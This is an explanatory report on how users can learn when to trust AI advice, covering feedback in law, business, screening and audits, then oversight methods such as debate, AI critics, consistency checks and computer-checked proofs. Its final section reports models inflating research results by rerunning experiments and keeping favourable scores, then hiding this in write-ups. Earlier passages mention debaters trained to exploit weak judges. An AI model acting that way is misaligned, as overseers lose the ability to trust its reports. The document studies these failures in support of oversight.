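Lawyers can verify some of an AI's work almost immediately. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. He could have found out within minutes by searching a legal database, a source independent of the AI.

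Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the case and competent lawyers can disagree about what it means. Judging whether the argument was the best one to make is harder still. The lawyer sees only what happened with the argument she used, and if the parties settle, no court will rule on it.

Verdicts are also a noisy measure of the quality of an AI's advice. Suppose the better of two arguments wins 55% of cases and the worse one wins 45%. It would take about 4,300 cases with each system to distinguish an AI that picks the better argument 90% of the time from one that picks it 60% of the time. At 20 trials a year, that is more than 200 years per system.

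### Advice to entrepreneurs and executives

Business owners see their sales every day, which might help them judge an AI adviser. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues report a five-month randomised trial of one with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. Some could ask an assistant that used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, for business advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

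The AI had no detectable effect on average performance. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15% from access to the AI, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. The reasons for this difference are less certain, because the researchers did not randomly assign what people asked or which suggestions they followed.

The entrepreneurs would have found it very hard to discover these effects themselves. Suppose a shop's monthly profit typically varies by 40% around its average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% gain, the owner would need to compare about 112 months with the AI and 112 without it, or more than nine years of each. Detecting an 8% loss would take about 33 years of each. A struggling owner who took bad advice just before a busy season could easily credit the AI with the rise in sales.

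The trial could find a difference because it had hundreds of businesses and a comparison group, but it provides little evidence about which individual suggestions were good. An owner might learn that from a small test with quick results, such as putting up a new sign on randomly chosen days and checking whether more people come into the shop.

In 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described in *Harvard Business Review* an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the chip maker Nvidia a month ahead. The participants then either discussed the question with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and could revise their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues.

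The finding about accuracy is weaker than one might expect from the number of participants. All the forecasts concerned a single share, so one surprise in its price could make hundreds of them wrong. If the price had risen enough, the more optimistic group's forecasts would have been more accurate. The increase in confidence does not depend on what the price did, and it is harder to justify, because a chatbot is unlikely to provide much information about next month's price that investors don't already have.

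Both groups could have checked their forecasts after a month, so the feedback was accurate and fairly quick. They could have learned from many such forecasts that neither they nor the AI could predict share prices, but after only one they could easily have concluded that they or the AI could.

Other business outcomes are more predictable. Wright and colleagues cite research that found that interest rate forecasts were very well calibrated. A manager who asks an AI to predict next month's sales of an established product can compare the forecast with the result every month, unless the product sells out. Advice about entering a new market may take years to prove right or wrong, and a company that enters will not see what would have happened if it had stayed out.

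### The same job can be kind and wicked

Professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. The idea also applies to what people can learn about an AI. In each field, users can check some of the AI's answers, but others are seldom tested in practice, so a person's profession is a poor guide to whether they can calibrate their trust.

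| Field | What users can readily learn about the AI | What users can seldom learn from their own cases |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | How often it mistakes a nipple shadow for disease | How often both it and the radiologist miss a tumour |
| Bail | How often released defendants with low risk scores fail to return | How often jailed defendants would have returned |
| Legal practice | Whether it invents cases | Whether it recommends the best argument |
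| Business | How accurately it forecasts next month's sales | Whether its advice to enter a new market was right |

Many people use the same AI for both kinds of task, and they may trust it too much on one because it has done well on the other. A lawyer who has checked 300 of an AI's citations and found them all real can rule out an invention rate above about 1%, so she can reasonably check its next citations less often. But she has learned very little from those checks about whether to follow its advice to reject a settlement.

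## Building feedback where the work supplies none

The lawyer who has checked 300 of an AI's citations could check more for years without learning whether its advice on settlements is any good. She can learn that only if somebody supplies outcomes that her work does not. Organisations can simulate cases, plant cases whose answers they know, check a random sample, keep better records or publish the AI's results. None of these methods fixes all four failures of feedback, so an organisation has to know whether its outcomes are missing, selective, late or wrong before it chooses a method.

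### Practising on simulated cases

A computer can simulate thousands of outcomes in minutes. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, tested whether such experience helps people with problems they usually get wrong when they only read a description. One was the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. Someone who plays the game 100 times can see that switching wins more often without working out why.

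In the first experiment, participants with varying knowledge of statistics answered seven such problems with and without simulated outcomes. In the second, participants interpreted a regression analysis (an estimate of how one quantity varies with another) to make investment decisions. In both experiments, even people who knew little statistics gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes one at a time. Hogarth and colleagues later noted that these people were also confident in their answers.

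The accountant could practise this way with the AI that screens expense claims. Suppose she knows that 10% of claims break the rules, that the AI flags 70% of those, and that it wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A program could generate random claims at these rates and show her, for each one, whether the AI flagged it and whether it broke the rules. After 10,000 claims, she would have seen about 300 misses, which she does not see in her ordinary work. Simulation also makes rare errors visible. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, 10,000 simulated answers will include about ten.

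But someone has to give the program the 10%, the 70% and the 5%. If the AI really flags only 40% of bad claims, the accountant will finish her practice confident in the wrong figure. A simulation can make up for missing, selective or late outcomes only when somebody has already measured the AI, and people who practice on it will learn any error in that measurement.

### Planting cases with known answers

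Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb in a bag, so they get hardly any feedback on whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the system inserted it.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The system planted an image in 2.9% of bags. The average detection rate rose over the four years, passing 90% after about two and a half. The screeners may have become better at finding weapons, but they may also have come to recognise the planted images, or the airport may have hired better screeners. The study had no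 comparison group that saw no planted images, so the rise is weak evidence that planting them improved anyone's skill.

Covert tests give better evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. The airport also ran 1,184 of these tests, in which people tried to get such items past the screeners, who found 79% of them. A screener whose detection rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Detection rates were higher on planted images than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90% of planted weapons would probably find a smaller share of real ones.

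Buser and colleagues also calculated how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a certain number of images gives a reliability of *r*, then *k* times as many give

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum. Reaching 0.9 required 357 images per screener. Buser and colleagues consider 0.9 ideal when a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommends combining many results before judging a screener, and using a large set of images that represents the items screeners have to find.

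The average screener saw 93 planted images in about seven weeks. An accountant who asks an AI five questions a week would need about 12 years to see that many planted cases if the proportion were the same. Her firm would have to plant cases more often or give her a batch of them in one afternoon.

The firm would also have to decide what to plant. Occasionally replacing a correct AI answer with a wrong one would show the firm whether she catches mistakes, but it wouldn't teach her how often the AI makes them. If the firm plants errors in 3% of answers and the AI makes a serious error in 0.1%, she would see about 30 planted errors for each real one. Unless the firm tells her afterwards which were planted, she may come to distrust a system that is nearly always right. To teach her about the AI, the firm should instead ask it old questions with settled answers and show her its unaltered responses.

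Cases planted with known errors give people quick feedback where their work provides none, but only on the kinds of mistakes that somebody thought to plant. An accountant who has practised catching deductions that an AI made up may still miss a tax treaty that it misread.

### Checking a random sample

An audit can find mistakes that nobody anticipated, because it samples the work itself. In the screening example, the first system left 885 claims unflagged, of which 30 broke the rules, and the second left 860, of which five did. If the accountant checks a random 5% of each system's unflagged claims, or about 44, she will find on average 1.5 misses with the first system and 0.25 with the second. Each claim she checks stands for 20, so she multiplies the misses she finds by 20 to estimate the total.

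| Misses she finds | Chance with the first system | Chance with the second system | Her estimate of all the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 77% | 0 |
| One | 34% | 20% | 20 |
| Two | 26% | 2% | 40 |
| Three or more | 18% | Under 1% | 60 or more |

Her estimate can only be a multiple of 20, so it can't be right in either case. She also has a fair chance of finding no misses with the worse system. Detecting the difference takes about 380 checked claims from each system, by the earlier formula for comparing two accuracies. Nine accountants would check that many between them, so a firm with nine users of each system could detect the difference after one round of audits if it pooled their records.

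Multiplying by 20 also corrects for selective feedback. Suppose 20 accountants use the first system and pool their results. They checked every flagged claim and found 1,400 bad ones, and they audited one in 20 of the other claims and found another 30. If they just added these up, they would conclude that the AI had flagged 1,400 of 1,430 bad claims, or 98%. But because they audited only one in 20 unflagged claims, the 30 misses represent about 600. The AI therefore flagged 1,400 of about 2,000 bad claims, or 70%, which is its true sensitivity.

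In general, a case that had probability π of being sampled counts 1/π times. A miss with a 5% chance of being audited then adds 20 to the total one time in 20, so on average it adds one, as it would if the accountants checked everything. The rule works only if every case has some chance of being checked, because weighting can't make up for a kind of case that nobody ever checks.

The claims do not all need the same chance of being checked. Suppose 20 of the first system's 30 misses are among 100 claims for foreign travel. If the accountant checks 20 of those claims and 24 of the other 785, she still checks 44 in all but finds about 4.3 misses on average instead of 1.5. To estimate the total, she counts each miss she finds on foreign travel five times and each of the others about 33 times. The estimate's typical error falls only from about 24 claims to about 19, because the ten misses outside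 foreign travel are still hard to find and each one she finds changes the estimate a lot.

Audits also help users whose first impressions would otherwise determine how much more they learn about the AI. An accountant who trusts the AI can keep checking 5% of the answers she accepts, and one who has given up on it can still ask it 5% of her questions. The rate has to stay the same whatever the user thinks of the AI, or the bias that Denrell described will return.

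A check can still give the wrong answer. An auditor who knows that the AI passed a claim may be inclined to pass it too, so the firm should hide the AI's verdict until the auditor has decided. Some outcomes can't be checked at all. A lender can approve a few random applicants it would normally refuse to see whether they repay, but few courts would release defendants at random to see who returned to court.

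### Recording the advice, the decision and the outcome

A decision log lets a user match an outcome that arrives late with the advice behind it. It also guards against a memory error in which people remember an answer they rejected as one that was wrong. The log is most useful if the accountant enters her own answer before she sees the AI's. She can then compare how often each of them was right and check whether they make the same mistakes. If she also records each case's chance of being audited, she can use it to weight the results later.

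Software can look for patterns in such a log. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) used contextual bandits, which are algorithms that choose among options based on the details of a case and learn from the reward that follows. For each decision, the algorithm received facts about the case, the opinions of the person and the AI, and the answer they were about to give. It then estimated the best answer and marked each opinion that matched its estimate as one to trust.

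Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration by the reward a team loses:

*T* = total reward from the best possible decisions − total reward from the decisions made

This counts some losses that knowing when to trust the AI could not have prevented. If the accountant is wrong on 30% of wage questions and the AI on 10%, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 3%. She would lose those cases even if she always knew whether to believe herself or the AI.

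On data from three earlier studies of AI-assisted decisions, the algorithms' choices earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original participants' choices. Henrique and Santos did not test whether people would follow such an indicator. Users would also have to learn how far to trust it. The indicator also depends on the outcomes recorded in the log. If the accountant records results only for the answers she accepted, the software has no more evidence than she does about the ones she rejected.

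### Showing how often the AI has been right

A developer's test results can spare users much of this work, if the test cases resemble theirs. Suppose an AI correctly answers 90% of a developer's 900 test questions about wages and 60% of its 100 questions about foreign income, for an overall score of 87%. The accountant asks equal numbers of each. If the developer publishes the two rates separately, she can weight each by its share of her own questions to find the accuracy she should expect: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

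That will not help if her questions about foreign income are harder than the ones in the test. The earlier formula for carrying a record over to a new version of an AI also applies. If accuracy on foreign income typically differs by ten percentage points between a published test and a particular office, even a test with unlimited questions gives her only as much information as checking about 24 answers herself.

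A running total from the user's own cases avoids this mismatch. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had online participants run a simulated bread shop. Each day, participants chose how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. In 30 of the rounds, an AI suggested a different number after they had chosen. One group also saw the AI's cumulative profit next to their own.

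At the end, that group's trust in the AI averaged 4.84 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 among people who had seen only the suggestions. They followed the AI in 48% of rounds and the other group did so in 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Always following the AI would have raised participants' profits by about 10% on average, and only 52 of the 609 people in the analysis earned more than the AI did. Altintas and colleagues recruited the group that saw the totals four months after the others, so some of the difference in trust may reflect who took part.

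A running total is especially useful when single results depend heavily on luck. If demand is low one day, a good order looks like a mistake, but good and bad luck roughly cancel out over 30 days. The researchers knew the demand, so they could calculate what the AI would have earned even when participants ignored it. A real shop can't always do this, because when it sells out it doesn't know how much more customers would have bought.

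A running total, like the single accuracy figure Lu and Yin gave their participants, can't show the user when to follow the AI and when to overrule it.

### Feedback on one's judgment and feedback on the task

People can also learn from summaries of how well they have been judging, or from instruction about the task. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared the two approaches in 84 students who knew little about art history. The students saw 100 slides of artworks, half of them hard and half easy, and gave the probability that each artwork came from the later of two periods.

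One group then received performance feedback. Each student saw a graph comparing their stated probabilities with how often they had been right, and got a few minutes of personal advice, especially on avoiding unjustified extreme probabilities. Another group received what Stone and Opel call environmental feedback, a 30-minute lecture on the four periods in the test. A third group got neither. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. In the table, overconfidence is a group's average confidence minus its percentage of right answers.

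| Slides and group | Overconfidence before and after | Right answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 19 and 11 points | 56% and 58% |
| Hard, lecture | 18 and 18 points | 57% and 71% |
| Hard, neither | 19 and 17 points | 58% and 60% |
| Easy, performance feedback | 4 and −2 points | 73% and 75% |
| Easy, lecture | 4 and 11 points | 74% and 81% |
| Easy, neither | 5 and 2 points | 75% and 79% |

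Performance feedback made students less overconfident, mainly because they said 0% or 100% less often, but it did not make them better at telling the periods apart. The lecture improved students' ability to tell the periods apart, most clearly on the hard slides, but it also made them more overconfident on the easy ones. They knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much. The group with no training also became better at telling the periods apart on the easy slides, so practice may explain much of the lecture group's gain there.

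The accountant who gives every AI answer a 75% chance of being right shows why a user may need both kinds of feedback. Performance feedback wouldn't reveal her error unless it separated wages from foreign income. If a colleague instead warned her that the AI is weak on foreign income, she would know which answers to doubt but not how much to doubt them. She might lower her trust in them to 20%, when the right figure is 60%.

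Learning the result of each question can raise or lower people's confidence. Stone and Opel describe an experiment in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who did not were overconfident. In another experiment, feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

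### When training teaches the wrong lesson

Any method that relies on specially chosen cases risks teaching people something that is true of those cases but false of their work. This may have happened in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), which aimed to help people judge an AI's advice critically when they have no figures on its performance. The 234 participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, helped by an AI that highlighted the words behind each verdict.

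Participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten. For three of the four groups, the middle eight were a debugging exercise. They corrected misleading highlights and said whether the AI's verdict was right, and the software then told them the answer. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

The exercise did not improve people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Before it, they thought the AI had been right on about six of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. Their estimate for the last ten was about the same. They also relied on the AI less after the exercise. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. Their own accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

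He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off, but the choice of cases could have had the same effect. The AI was right on 80% of the reviews in the main task but on only half of those in the exercise, because the researchers wanted to show its strengths and weaknesses equally. Anyone who took the exercise as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance. However, changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the exercise may not have caused the decline.

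Audits are less exposed to this danger because they sample the user's own cases. For simulations and planted cases, the trainer can tell people how the mix differs from their work, for example that the AI will be wrong in four of eight training cases but two of ten later. That may not be enough. Hogarth and colleagues point out that correcting for a mismatch requires people to reflect on their own reasoning, which they may be unable to do.

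Regular feedback can also discourage people from looking for their own. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see weapons only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it planted nothing, even though the bag could still contain a real weapon. They also recommend frequent covert tests because these remind screeners that a threat can be real.

An accountant who practises on old tax questions could fall into the same habit if the correct ruling always appears a second after her answer. Before showing her the ruling, her trainer could make her say how she would check the AI's answer. The trainer could then withhold the ruling in a growing share of cases. If she stops looking things up when the rulings stop appearing, she is not ready to work with the AI alone, even if she was well calibrated when she could see them.

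## Overseeing AI on tasks that have no known answer

The accountant's trainer can withhold a ruling because somebody knows what it was. People also give AI systems tasks for which nobody can supply the answer, at least not by the time the user has to decide. This happens for four reasons, and feedback can still help in each case.

| Situation | Example from the accountant's office | What feedback can still do |
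|---|---|---|
| The answer exists but costs a lot to check | Whether the AI sorted 50,000 receipts correctly | Estimate the error rate from a random sample |
| The answer will arrive later | Whether a court will accept a new kind of deduction | Score the AI on past disputes it has not seen, and look for contradictions in its forecasts now |
| The question exceeds the overseer's skill | Whether the AI has read a tax treaty correctly, when the accountant has never worked with treaties | Use questions that a specialist has settled to test how well she judges the AI's answers |
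| People do not agree on an answer | Whether a client should hand the family business to her children this year | Check the facts and sums behind the advice, and measure how far experts disagree |

In the first situation, the accountant can pay someone to check more receipts. In the third, money helps only if a better judge exists. A specialist can correct her on treaties, but the best chess programs play so far above human level that no grandmaster can reliably correct their moves.

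### Questions with hidden answers

An experimenter who knows the answer to a task can measure how well overseers do without knowing it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests two kinds of task for this. One is work that an expert can easily check but the overseers can't. The other is research completed after the AI's training data ended, so the result is known but isn't in that data.

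In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran tests of the first kind with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, and wrote one true and one false statement about each of ten aspects of every topic. About half of participants started with a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

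Participants chose the statement they believed, read an AI's arguments, and chose again. Some read a single AI adviser's arguments for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it. Others read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The researchers also used weaker AI models as judges. The table shows how often different judges chose the true statement.

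| Judge and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, debate, then a different question on the same topic | 51% | 58% |
| Groups of people, debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

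Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, but tossing a coin would have raised it to 50% on average. The group had only about 90 people, so chance could explain the gap between 50% and 58%, as well as the gap between the final scores for debate and for the single adviser. Better evidence comes from a larger group who read a debate before discussing it with others. After reading it, 63% were right, and the discussion did not raise that figure.

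Even if an improvement of this size is real, an overseer would still be wrong about a third of the time. Confident judgments were more accurate. When judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of the judgments were that confident. An overseer who acted only on those would leave nearly three-quarters of the questions undecided and still be wrong on a quarter of the rest.

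These results apply to real oversight only if people and AI systems behave the same way when nobody knows the answer. The hidden-answer questions (the learning setting) could differ from the unanswered ones (the target setting) in at least two ways. First, every test question has an answer that some person has found, so the test can't include questions that nobody can answer. Second, Claude Opus 4.5 was following instructions to argue and had no special training to win debates. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI debaters trained to win debates judged by a weaker AI learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

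### Debate and AI-written criticism

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose an AI tells the accountant that a treaty exempts her client, but leaves out the clause that rules this out. She may never look for the clause, but a second AI trying to win the argument has a reason to quote it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment where people judged a single adviser, many of their mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

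Debaters seem to help most when they have information that the judge lacks. In the experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone.

The premise about lying can also fail. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's wrong answer 17% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority switched to the right answer only 9% of the time. In panels of different models, judges in a correct minority switched 11% of the time and those in a wrong minority 28%. An organisation that uses several AI judges should therefore probably avoid using copies of the same model.

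Repeated checks can make up for a weak judge, but not for mistakes the judge repeats in every round. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake carrying it out. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one round at most 30% of the time, and five independent rounds at most 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time. But if the person shares the misconception behind one false claim in 20, and makes the same mistake about it in every round, at least 5% of false claims survive no matter how many rounds there are.

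*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can verify the right claim and still do harm by steering how the judge interprets the evidence. The accountant might correctly conclude that a deduction is legal, but fear inspections too much because one debater kept mentioning them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having the AIs work together to resolve their disagreements, since a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. That removes the reward for winning, but two systems with the same blind spot may have no disagreement to resolve.

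AI-written criticism is a simpler version of debate. The judge sees an answer, and one AI looks for flaws in it. Suppose the accountant receives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A critic finds the flaw in 80 of those and raises mistaken objections to 180 of the 900 right answers. If she can tell a good objection from a bad one, she will reject the 80 and keep the 180. If she can't, and rejects every answer the critic objects to, 69% of her rejections will be mistakes. Either way, she will accept 20 wrong answers because the critic didn't object to them.

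Criticism helps if a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. This is usually true of an arithmetic error, but much less so of an objection to how the AI interprets a treaty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests both critics and debates, cites an analysis of four oversight games, of which debate worked best. However, all four succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

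### Answers that contradict each other

Someone who can't tell which of two answers is right may still notice that they can't both be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr built a general test on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They ask an AI questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. If the AI's answers are not related in that way, at least one of them is wrong.

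The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. In a chess position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Leela scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The researchers compared its scores for rotated and mirrored versions of 200,000 such positions, and they differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A novice can tell that these are mistakes without knowing the right score. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before scoring made the failures only three to seven times rarer. A program designed to search for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

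The researchers then asked two older OpenAI models to forecast future events. The table shows how often each model's answers were strongly inconsistent, meaning they scored above 0.2 for inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What consistent forecasts would do | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 53% | 11% | 3% |
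| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 31% | 13% | 17% |
| Change over time | The number of people who have climbed Everest never falls | 42% | 16% | – |
| Bayes's rule | The chances of two events fit the chance of each given the other | 69% | 59% | 69% |

A consistency check can be done before the event, and it works even where selective feedback hides the outcome. In the same study, GPT-3.5 decided whether 1,560 defendants should get bail. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it after the researchers had made the defendant's criminal record worse. We can tell this is wrong without knowing what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

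Contradictions set a minimum on the number of errors but no maximum. Suppose the accountant asks each of 100 questions in two wordings and gets contradictory answers to 12 of them. At least 12 of the 200 answers, or 6%, are wrong. But an AI that misreads the treaty the same way each time will never contradict itself, so the true error rate could be much higher. To trust an AI because it is consistent, she has to assume that its errors vary with the wording.

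Training an AI to pass the checks would weaken that assumption. The last column of the table shows how this could happen. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, it nearly passed the negation check but did not improve on the others. Someone who had run only the negation check would have thought GPT-4 had become a much more coherent forecaster.

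### From easier tasks to harder ones

People often trust an AI with hard tasks because it did well on easier ones. Developers rely on a similar inference when they train a model on tasks they can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't.

Suppose the accountant has checked tax questions that take up to ten steps to solve, and the AI gets 90% of the ten-step questions right. If it is equally likely to slip at each step and never notices, it will get 0.9⁵ = 59% of 50-step questions right and 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of 100-step questions. If it goes back and corrects its slips, it might stay close to 90%. Her result on ten-step questions fits both possibilities. She could check a few 20-step questions, of which the AI would get 81% right if it never noticed its slips, but she would still have to assume that nothing new goes wrong on 100-step questions.

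Experiments give mixed support for the developers' hope that training on easy problems prepares models for hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes one study in which models trained on easy examples did almost as well on hard tests as models trained on hard examples, and others in which training on hard examples worked better. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained on easier problems failed to carry their skill over to harder ones. Researchers could detect these failures only because the hard questions had known answers.

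A task's form may matter more than its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most training methods improved performance on harder problems of the same form, even when the model had trained only on easy ones. When the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was almost zero or negative. An accountant who has checked an AI's answers to textbook questions should therefore be cautious when giving it a client's jumbled emails, even if the tax problem in them is simple.

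Even measurements on checkable tasks can become unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in June that it did not consider its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It instead judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have two ways to justify trusting an AI on unchecked tasks after training it on checked ones. They can understand how training generalises well enough to predict the result, or they can find a way to evaluate the hard task itself. With the second, they would no longer need easier tasks as evidence of how the AI performs on the hard one, though training on easier tasks might still take fewer resources.

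### Proofs that a computer can check

Sometimes a new tool turns a task that is hard to check into one with immediate feedback. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In the first year after a German prize for a proof was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 incorrect attempts. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and after two months of checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

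In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checkable proof of the theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every logical step. The proof runs to 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. When an agent finished proving one of these, Lean could check whether the proof was valid, and other agents could then build on it.

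A proof checker provides about as kind a learning environment as there is. It gives a quick verdict on every attempt, and the verdict does not depend on how convincing the argument sounds. This makes calibrated trust in the AI largely unnecessary. Even if Claude had been wrong in 99% of its attempts, the theorems that passed would be just as sound. Readers still have to trust the checker, its assumptions and the statement it checked.

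A person needs to check the statement because Lean verifies only what someone has written in its language. If the formal version of Fermat's theorem had required *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet the condition and the proof would be trivial. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads his own project to formalise the theorem, reports in *FLT* (2026), on the blog Xena, that he compiled the code and repeated the comparison.

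Fermat's theorem is an easy case to check because its statement involves only whole numbers, powers and addition. Jireh Loreaux made this point in a Lean community forum discussion (2023), and called it folly to think that formal verification requires no human checking. A statement about more abstract objects may depend on hundreds of definitions, and an error in any of them could change what the theorem means.

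The checker can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of code that Lean appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. Two parts of the software split the same piece of text differently, and the security firm used the resulting contradiction to "prove" a false statement. The fault was outside the kernel, the small core that checks proofs, and anyone who listed the proof's assumptions would have seen an extra one. Lean's developers fixed the fault within days. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard assumptions, so this trick does not cast doubt on it.

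Formal checking helps most when people can state exactly what they want. A software supplier could prove that a tax program never produces a negative bill, but a program that always answered zero would also pass that test. Writing down every requirement for a correct tax return would be much harder than checking the proof.

### Research without a quick verdict

AI research contains both kinds of task. Software can immediately measure whether a change makes a program faster, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI agents now write code, run experiments and in some projects propose their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

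*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training method that would match one human researchers had developed. The models had never seen the recent paper describing that method. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

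Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept favourable scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. One write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other left them out. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will typically be 1.5 points above the method's true average, and a reader who sees only that run will think the method works. The write-ups also described the models' methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which removes part of the benefit of delegating it.

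Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a less clearly defined task. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage for each. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

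The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach, but the faults they found were serious. The agent completed all the engineering without help, but it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. A second system made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail. The researchers plan to test newer models.

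AI reviewers criticised the agent's papers over dozens of rounds. They never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and kept the same research design. The reviewers were right about these two papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, so we can't tell from this how well they would recognise a good paper.

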